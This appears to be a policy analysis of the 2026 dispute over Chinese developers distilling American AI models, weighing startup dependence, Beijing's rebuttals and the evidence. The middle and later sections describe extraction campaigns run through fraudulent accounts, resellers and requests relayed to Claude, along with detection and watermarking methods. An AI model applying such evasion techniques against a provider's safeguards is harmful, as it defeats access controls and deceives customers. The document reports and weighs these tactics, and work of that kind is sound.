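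Others have dropped the qualification. A document from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of US startups build applications on Chinese models. An article titled *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* applies the figure to all US AI startups. Cotton's office uses the figure to warn about China's influence, and the startups cite similar evidence to argue for continued access, so both sides have a reason to prefer the larger claim.

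Doshi warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies at once. Huxiu says nearly half of surveyed startups run directly on Chinese open-weight models, but doesn't identify the survey. A company that reaches DeepSeek through OpenRouter can usually switch to another model by changing a line of code, and then test whether its product still works. Switching takes longer for a company that has fine-tuned Qwen on its own data. Cost may be the larger problem. Without a discount of 60 to 90 per cent, the same tokens would cost 2.5 to 10 times as much, which a startup with thin margins might not survive. Hundreds of failures are possible, but neither Doshi nor Huxiu provides company accounts to support that estimate.

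### American open-weight alternatives

A startup would lose much less from a ban if it could switch to an American open-weight model that was just as good. According to Huxiu, the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models as valuable to startups, researchers and people who handle sensitive data, and called for leading American open models based on American values. The plan also called for stronger export controls on computing power. Huxiu considers the two policies consistent, since the United States can share weights freely while keeping control of the chips needed to train them.

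The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, is campaigning for a dedicated effort to regain the US lead in open models. It argues that the US needs this lead to advance research, win customers and secure its own AI supply. Its supporters include the chief executive of Hugging Face and a research director at Nvidia.

American companies have begun to offer open-weight alternatives. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Nvidia publishes a family called Nemotron, and Reflection AI, one of the original signatories, is behind an American open-weight effort called Beam. But the best open-weight models were still Chinese in early December 2026. According to Huxiu, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, might be the most capable open-weight model then available. K3 later became the first Chinese model to overtake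 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major programming leaderboard, though this doesn't show that it matches them at other work.

The American alternatives also draw on Chinese work. Masad said that the American company Thinking Machines Lab had used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 to help train its open model Inkling. Lucas Atkins, chief technology officer of the American developer Arcee AI, said his company had learned a great deal from Chinese open models. A ban that covered research and training would slow some of the companies whose models are supposed to replace the Chinese ones.

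Money is another obstacle. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed because it sells access to them, and publishing the weights would give up much of that income. Nvidia has a better reason to publish, because every model that runs on its hardware helps it sell chips. Without a sponsor of that kind, an American laboratory that gives away a frontier model has trouble recovering its research costs. The public computing power and shared datasets that the signatories request would lower those costs but not remove them.

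### Commercial interests and copied work

The signatories stand to gain from the policy they recommend. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. Microsoft's cloud offers more than 11,000 models, by Huxiu's count, and customers who can choose among them have less reason to buy only from OpenAI or Anthropic. Huxiu observes that the companies present their commercial interests as national ones, calling a larger chip market "diffusion" and a cloud catalogue "competition". It adds that they don't need to lie, since the public can benefit too.

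Nvidia's gain is less certain when the model is Chinese. Alibaba's cloud unit said its own chips could run K3, and a computing platform using Huawei's chips had also adapted to it by late July, as Feng reported. Widespread use of K3 could therefore help Nvidia's Chinese competitors too.

The number of signatures overstates the number of independent voices. Y Combinator signed both letters. It also launched the American Innovators Network with Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 (Axios, 2025), and the network and both firms signed the second letter. Harry Godfrey, who leads the Little Tech Association, said in an interview that some groups claiming to speak for startups depend on money from the largest technology companies, and that startups fund his own group (Lawson, 2026).

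A more serious reply from supporters of penalties is that the models startups use may be cheap partly because of unauthorised copying. If Moonshot saved money by training on Claude's answers, Anthropic's spending helped lower the prices American developers pay. Neither group of signatories answers this directly. The startups write about access, and Nvidia and Microsoft's group condemns unlawful extraction without discussing any particular model.

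Copying could explain why an open-weight model exists, but not most of the price of using it. A company that hosts the model pays for chips, electricity and staff. If the licence is free, the company pays nothing towards training, so its costs are the same whether the developer spent $200 million or $2 billion. But if training had cost the developer the larger amount, it might have released a weaker model, released it later or kept the weights to itself.

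A ban on using K3 would not compensate Anthropic for the copying, and it would mostly hurt customers who had no part in it. Action against Moonshot alone would be better targeted. Startups could keep using the weights they already have, unless the measure also banned that, but the next model might reach them later or not at all.

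## China's position

The Chinese government objects both to punishing Moonshot alone and to a wider ban. Its fullest replies came in two statements from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), one on 27 July 2026, after Kratsios accused Moonshot, and the other on 9 September, the day after the US security agencies published their advisory. The ministry denies the accusations but also defends distillation, and it says Washington wants to protect a few American companies from competition.

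### The ministry's arguments

In April the Chinese embassy dismissed the White House's accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 23 July a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and international cooperation, and said that politicising technology served nobody's interests. The state-run Global Times, which carried his remarks, reported no answer to the charge that Moonshot had trained on Fable's outputs.

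Four days later MOFCOM said that the American threats "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice". It added that Chinese companies release their models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are already ahead in certain capabilities.

If a Chinese and an American model come out in the same week, the Chinese developer probably didn't train on the finished American model, but it could have trained on the previous one. A lead in some skill is better evidence of original work than close release dates, because a model trained only to imitate another will not usually outperform it. Even then, a company can distil some skills and develop others itself.

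The ministry's denial is compatible with its defence of distillation, since one can deny an act and also argue that it was legal. But if distillation is as ordinary as the ministry says, it would be surprising if no Chinese company had tried it on the strongest models available.

In September the ministry also accused some American companies of abusing their market position to impose "unfair terms" in their terms of use, such as broad geographic restrictions, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said it suspected Washington of using the distillation charges to endorse those terms. It described distillation as a way to bring AI to developing countries and accused the United States of turning a global resource into the property of a handful of companies.

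If Anthropic's terms are illegitimate, breaking them is a lesser offence or no offence at all. This argument has some force against Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China, but less against the clause that forbids customers to train competing models, because that clause applies everywhere. An American startup that used Claude to train a rival model without Anthropic's consent would also break it.

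### American companies and Chinese models

The ministry's charge of a double standard depends partly on what American companies do with Chinese models. In July it said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and in September it cited American companies' own research reports. It didn't name a company either time.

*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Composer 2, a model that the American coding company Cursor launched in March. Developers noticed the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its API responses, and a Cursor co-founder, Aman Sanger, then admitted that the company had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. His colleague Lee Robinson later said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went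 into Composer 2.

Cursor further trained Moonshot's published weights, which is a large part of what open weights are for. The Fudan scholars count this as distillation, but it is a different technique. Cursor can fairly be criticised for not crediting Moonshot at the launch, though it did not have to get round any barrier to obtain the model.

Other examples also show that American developers benefit from Chinese work, but not that anyone took it without permission. Nvidia, the search company Perplexity and Stanford University have all used Alibaba's Qwen models in some of their work, according to The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) cites American products built on Chinese open models. Thinking Machines Lab's reported use of Kimi to help train Inkling may come closer to distillation,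 but Moonshot had published Kimi too.

The Fudan article has an older example that supports Beijing's position better. Well before the present dispute, American researchers trained Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, on the outputs of OpenAI's closed GPT models. They did so openly and on a small scale, so the charge of a double standard is strongest against people who call any distillation of American models theft, and much weaker against officials who object to secrecy and false accounts. The article also cites American developers' use of pirated books, a comparison that depends on copyright law.

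ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, banned the distillation of rival models in 2023, according to The Next Web. Its chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. ByteDance is not among the six companies named in the September advisory, which Caixin Global (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. If ByteDance kept to its own rule, Chinese companies can succeed commercially without distilling competitors' models, although the practice is common in China.

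### What the companies and their staff say

The ministry's denials don't establish what any particular company did, and some of the companies' own publications are in tension with them. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to AsiaOne. The paper shows that an accused company trained on outputs from American models, though not that it ran a covert or industrial-scale campaign.

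A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team could pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training. Two anonymous sources familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the American view that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. They called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

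On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial, because such safeguards can only delay a developer that wanted American models' answers. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. In public, the company emphasises its own engineering. When it released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 that week, it said that a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion parameters.

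### Chinese scholars on dependence

Chinese scholars quoted in the state press mostly support the government. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, told the Global Times that American politicians were using security and intellectual property as pretexts to slow Chinese companies' expansion abroad. He also saw domestic motives, including elections and lobbying by the makers of closed models.

The Fudan article makes a more technical argument. It accepts that distillation can be a shortcut but argues that it can't replace deeper innovation. Its examples include DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and sparse attention, which reduce the computing resources a model needs to process long texts. A developer can't obtain such designs by collecting another model's answers, so they are good examples of independent work, though they don't show where the training data came from.

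The same scholars expect American restrictions to raise the cost of the late stages of training and to leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training material generated by models). They think the pressure may push Chinese developers to innovate faster in the longer run. The short-term prediction is a significant admission, because losing American models' answers would hardly raise costs if those answers contributed little to Chinese models.

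The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used distillation to train Qwen on o1's answers were more worried about the effect on China. They warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies whose models they learn from. Their criticism undercuts the official account of self-reliance more than most American accusations do.

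### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Publishing weights helps a Chinese company reach customers it could not easily win or serve alone. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract developers, whose changes improve the models and attract more developers. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. The Fudan scholars put the figure at over 113,000, against 27,000 for Meta's Llama models. These totals indicate how widely developers have modified Qwen, but many derivatives are minor variations that few people use.

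Prices are low even on the Chinese companies' own services. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Fudan article. Z.AI priced its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash at 50 cents, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

The shortage of advanced chips is probably another reason for Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. If a company has enough chips to serve one million users, but five million want its model, the other four million will go to a competitor if it keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, cloud companies in other countries can serve those users on their own chips. The developer earns little or nothing from these users at first, but they build products around its model and may pay for a later one. Foreign companies that would never send their data to China can also use the model this way.

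The government officially supports open release. In September MOFCOM said that China encouraged open source and sharing, and cited the availability of Chinese models to American companies as proof of good faith. Companies and officials may not always favor openness. A developer that takes a clear lead has more reason to keep its weights private and sell access. Security could also matter. Fortune reported that many people expected a larger version of GLM-5.3 to rival the best American models in cyber capabilities, and any government might hesitate to let everyone download such a model.

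Chinese officials also encourage distillation, mainly for use in industry. Reuters found that government documents promote it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. A factory that needs a small model to inspect parts, for example, can distil one from Qwen without violating anyone's terms of use. The documents are therefore poor evidence that Beijing directs unauthorised distillation. According to Caixin Global, the US agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

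### From Chengdu to Shenzhen

In private, Chinese officials have been slightly more flexible. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. The Americans warned that collecting output from leading US models could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to such theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

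That account of the Chinese reply comes from one US official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. The talks may have taken place around a meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) reports that the ministers met in the city on 23 July.

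The Chinese offer would commit Beijing to very little. It is unsettled whether training on a model's answers infringes intellectual property, so Chinese regulators could keep their word without acting against any company. A promise to act against false accounts or unauthorised resellers would be easier to check, because it doesn't depend on who owns the answers.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping's May summit in Beijing led to plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, with Bessent leading the American delegation. China wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026). In September, the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

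Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. None of the results he described concerned distillation.

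Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called at the summit for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of the technology. Both governments seem able to agree on dangers they share, such as an autonomous weapon starting a war, but distillation is harder to agree on because one side's loss is the other's gain.

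### How China could retaliate

Each of MOFCOM's statements has included a threat. In July it promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests. In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies under the pretext of targeting distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It did not name a measure or a target either time.

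China's responses to other American restrictions in 2026 give some idea of what it might do. After Washington expanded its list of "Chinese military companies", MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten US entities on 22 June. The same day, the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. MOFCOM (2026) said that all of them were military-related. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) reports that in August China tightened export controls and opened a national security investigation into imported office equipment in response to measures by the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security.

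The ministry also keeps an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. When MOFCOM added the chip analysis company TechInsights in 2025, it said among its reasons that the company had helped foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises. It could easily make the same accusation against Anthropic, which has accused Chinese developers publicly and supports tighter chip controls. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a listing would probably cost it little. American manufacturers with Chinese customers or suppliers have much more to lose, though most have no part in the dispute.

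By early December 2026 Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, so it had not yet tested the September threat. Both governments also had a wider trade truce to protect, which, Ng reported, would run until 10 January 2027.

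## The evidence that extraction took place

China's Ministry of Commerce says the American accusations have no factual basis. Testing that denial requires separating three claims that are often grouped together as "distillation". An American provider can often show from its own logs that a company obtained answers from its model. Showing that the company trained on those answers usually requires evidence from inside the company, such as code, a research paper or an employee's account. Showing that the training made much difference would require comparing the finished model with one trained without the answers.

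There is strong public evidence that Chinese developers accessed US models. There is also good evidence that some Chinese models were trained on the outputs, but little evidence for the allegation that set off the July dispute, that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

### The February disclosures

OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out, the Taipei Times reported.

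The same day, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google had blocked such attempts throughout 2025 and traced them to private companies and researchers around the world. Mahmood later told the House committee that Google had accused Chinese companies, but an attribution that broad is poor evidence against any one of them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) also cautions that Google was assessing threats to its own products, and a company tends to appear as both victim and hero in such reports.

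Anthropic published much more specific claims on 23 February, reporting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three, which therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the responses to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

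### Why Anthropic's totals cannot simply be added

Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June about a larger campaign. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the operators sought Claude's skill in software engineering and in carrying out long tasks independently.

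Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of model extraction: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It gives counts for the first five.

| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
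| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| June letter, reported by Euronext | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Anthropic, September | Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
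| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, because 36 of the 45 days in the June letter fall in the period that the September figure covers. If the traffic was spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges appear in both figures, and only the 5.8 million from April are additional. The February figures come from earlier campaigns, so they can be added to September's, which gives about 206 million exchanges, or 212 million with Alibaba's April traffic. Adding up every row gives 235 million, but that counts the overlap twice.

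The Alibaba figures are also hard to reconcile. The June letter implies an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the period covered by the September report, Alibaba would have needed another 122 million between 6 June and 31 July to reach that report's total, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that traffic more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the Senate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found earlier traffic that it had missed. The September report does not explain how its total relates to the June figure.

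An exchange is also a small unit. When a model works as a programming agent, its software sends a new request at nearly every step, so one task can take dozens. At 50 requests per task, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 3 million tasks, which is still a lot of material. But the number of usable training examples Alibaba obtained can't be inferred from the count, and some exchanges produced none. Anthropic says most of the exchanges it counted for Z.AI over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning that the company had already collected.

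### Tying accounts to companies

Companies that Anthropic bars from using Claude don't sign up under their own names. Anthropic said in February that it had identified them from internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's published product plans.

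Such matches make it likely that people at these companies used Claude, but an engineer can use Claude without the employer running an extraction campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) describes a large grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at up to 90 per cent below the official price. It draws on Zilan Qian's profile of the market for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. An Alibaba programmer who wanted help with a bug might well buy access from the same reseller as a team collecting training data.

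To distinguish extraction from ordinary use, Anthropic looks for huge numbers of nearly identical prompts, sent from coordinated accounts and aimed at one skill. In the September report, it says Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. A programmer who only wanted working code would have no reason to do this thousands of times a day.

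Dividing the traffic among companies is harder, because they share suppliers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a reseller that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic therefore has to sort individual requests, and it could attribute some to the wrong company. Only an enormous error could reduce Alibaba's total to a level consistent with ordinary use, but a smaller one could matter for Xiaomi's total of 400,000.

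Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the analysis, because the logs are private and contain customers' data. The best available check is that OpenAI, a competitor with its own logs, independently accused DeepSeek. Anthropic has also given dates, account numbers and descriptions of the accused companies' internal systems, which makes its accusations easier to disprove than vague ones would be. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters when the September report came out, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Silence isn't an admission, but a company with an innocent explanation has had an opportunity to give it.

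### From answers to training data

A provider can usually see what its customers ask but not what they do with the answers. Some of the accused companies, however, apparently used Claude to build the software that processed Claude's answers. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation system, then launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain direct evidence of training, which is much stronger than an inference from the number of requests.

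Anthropic is equally definite that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It is less certain about Z.AI. It counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days that passed through a step for cleaning up Claude's reasoning, and concluded that Z.AI "likely" used the results in training.

The case against MiniMax in the September report is more circumstantial. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, conceals its link to MiniMax and doesn't offer MiniMax's own models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. That is a reasonable guess, but MiniMax could also have been reselling access for profit, and any company reselling Claude in China would want to hide its identity from Anthropic.

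According to the same report, Moonshot silently forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One request came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who exposed internal code and working passwords without knowing they were going to an American firm. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside programming tools.

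Forwarding a request to Claude is not in itself distillation, since a company short of chips might do it just to give customers a better answer. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. The rest may never have been used to train a Kimi model. Either way, the practice is awkward for Moonshot because its customers were paying for Kimi.

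Anthropic says Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce training material. SenseTime bought some of its material from data vendors, which had obtained it from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A company that buys transcripts can train on Claude's answers without opening an account, and Anthropic's counts would not include those transcripts. The totals could therefore understate how much of Claude's output Chinese developers trained on, even though not all of the recorded traffic was useful.

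The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne is valuable because it doesn't depend on an American company's logs. The reporters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. Chinese companies had developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the material.

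In several papers, researchers themselves describe training models on answers from American ones. Besides the work on Qwen by Alibaba and by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Reuters found a February 2026 paper by researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

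These papers establish that some people in China train models on the outputs of American models. However, they do this openly, and mostly use older American models to train small ones. None of the papers Reuters named describes how a company made a flagship model such as R1 or K3, and a laboratory that had used fraudulent accounts to build one would be unlikely to publish that.

### The security agencies' advisory

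In an advisory issued on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the US developers had. They said six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 at the latest. Anthropic's September report names five of the six, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory omits. The sixth is StepFun, which the agencies say used answers from Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model.

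Agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence if the agencies relied on logs that Anthropic and OpenAI had given them. The government may also have its own intelligence, but the agencies' paragraphs on DeepSeek and Moonshot list teacher models and skills without explaining how the agencies connected them to a training run. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. Scale is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what share of a model's training the answers made up.

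The lists contain some obvious problems. The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3, first released in December 2024, and R1, first released in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, and so was GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". The others came later. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so neither can have contributed to the original R1.

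DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times up to December 2025 without changing their names, and it could have used newer teacher models for those versions. That would support only part of the claim, because the agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so either the agencies' dates or their list of teacher models must be wrong.

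The claim about MiniMax has a similar timing problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, the agencies may mean a later version of M2.

Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially, so Moonshot had no access restriction to evade. It makes little sense to list this model alongside extraction from closed models. The list also includes one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana".

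These errors make the lists unreliable as evidence of which answers went into which model, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. They look like the result of combining records from different years under a few familiar model names. The unreliability matters most for the original R1, the model that started the dispute. The only models on the agencies' list that could have been sources for it are OpenAI's older ones.

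### Bessent's watermarks

A trace of the American model in the Chinese one would be more direct proof. Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. He named no Chinese model and gave no technical details.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model normally chooses at random between words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". In a watermarked model, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance.

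Suppose each choice is between two equally good words. Ordinary text agrees with the key about half the time. For $n$ choices with $m$ agreements, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{m - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If a student model has faintly picked up its teacher's pattern and agrees with it 52 per cent of the time, 100 choices give a $z$ of 0.4, which could easily occur by chance. With 10,000 choices, $z$ is 4, and chance would produce a result that high only about once in 30,000 tries. An investigator with the key and plenty of text could therefore detect even a weak trace, if the student had learned the pattern at all.

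Claude can't have been the source of such a trace in July. Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August, more than three weeks after Bessent spoke, and said it would apply to future models first. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, so Gemini could have been the source. Bessent may also have used the word loosely to mean familiar turns of phrase or a Chinese model that introduces itself as Claude. Those are weak evidence of extraction, because any developer that trains on the web will absorb some text written by American models.

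Even a real watermark would not necessarily show that extraction took place. If a Chinese company had forwarded a customer's question to an American model, the answer would carry the American watermark although the Chinese model had learned nothing. An investigator could rule this out by running the published weights on a separate machine. Anthropic says that watermarks are sparse in code, where most words have to be exact, and code is among the main things Chinese developers allegedly collected. Bessent's remark is not usable evidence without the name of a model, the watermark key and the test results.

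### Kimi K3 and the Fable dates

The next day, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3. Chow reported that the timing of the two releases immediately divided AI researchers.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June and suspended it for everyone on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. It restored access on 1 July. CSET dates Moonshot's release of K3 to 16 July, so Moonshot could have used Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before the release. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days later, but the extra time would matter only if it kept training the model after the release.

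Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X, joking that if it were true, the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other critics called the charge "political" and "reckless". Xian left out the three days in June, but they hardly change his point.

Moonshot can't have built K3 from Fable's answers. Training a model of K3's size from scratch usually takes months, so most of the work must have been finished or well advanced before Fable existed. But developers normally add another model's answers near the end, during fine-tuning, which can take days. Two weeks would have been enough to collect some answers and use them.

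It also would not have cost much. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens when Fable launched. At that full price, the output for 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would have cost Moonshot $25,000. That is 20 times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected. Moonshot already had the means to collect them, since by Anthropic's count it was sending Claude an average of 250,000 requests a day between May and July.

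Fable's safeguards would have made this harder. When Anthropic's detection systems flagged a request as distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. A company that sent 100,000 requests to Fable might therefore have received a mixture of the two models' answers. Anthropic also began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, so in late July it should still have had the records from 1 July onwards.

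The agencies said that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they gave no number. Anthropic, the alleged victim, does not repeat the claim in its September report, published shortly afterward, and names Opus in its account of Moonshot. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class, and it discusses Fable in connection with Z.AI, which tried to extract the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up.

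The two accounts could both be true. Moonshot might have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, the agencies might have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Anthropic might have left out some cases, since it presented its report as a selection. Still, if Anthropic had clear evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's best model, it would have had strong reason to publish it.

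On the day of Kratsios's accusation, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, Axios reported.

Kratsios's accusation would have been much stronger if he had named Opus. Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting Opus's reasoning for training during the months when K3 was nearing completion, and Opus had been available long enough that the 15-day objection would not apply. Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers, and some of them may well have gone into K3. Some may have come from Fable, but so far the public has only the government's claim that they did.

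## How much distillation explains of Chinese progress

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers vary widely because none of these developers has published versions of the same model trained with and without American models' answers.

The highest estimates come from Washington. The September advisory calls distillation the "core" of the six companies' development. NSA, CISA and FBI add that it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but don't say how much shorter. According to AsiaOne, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models.

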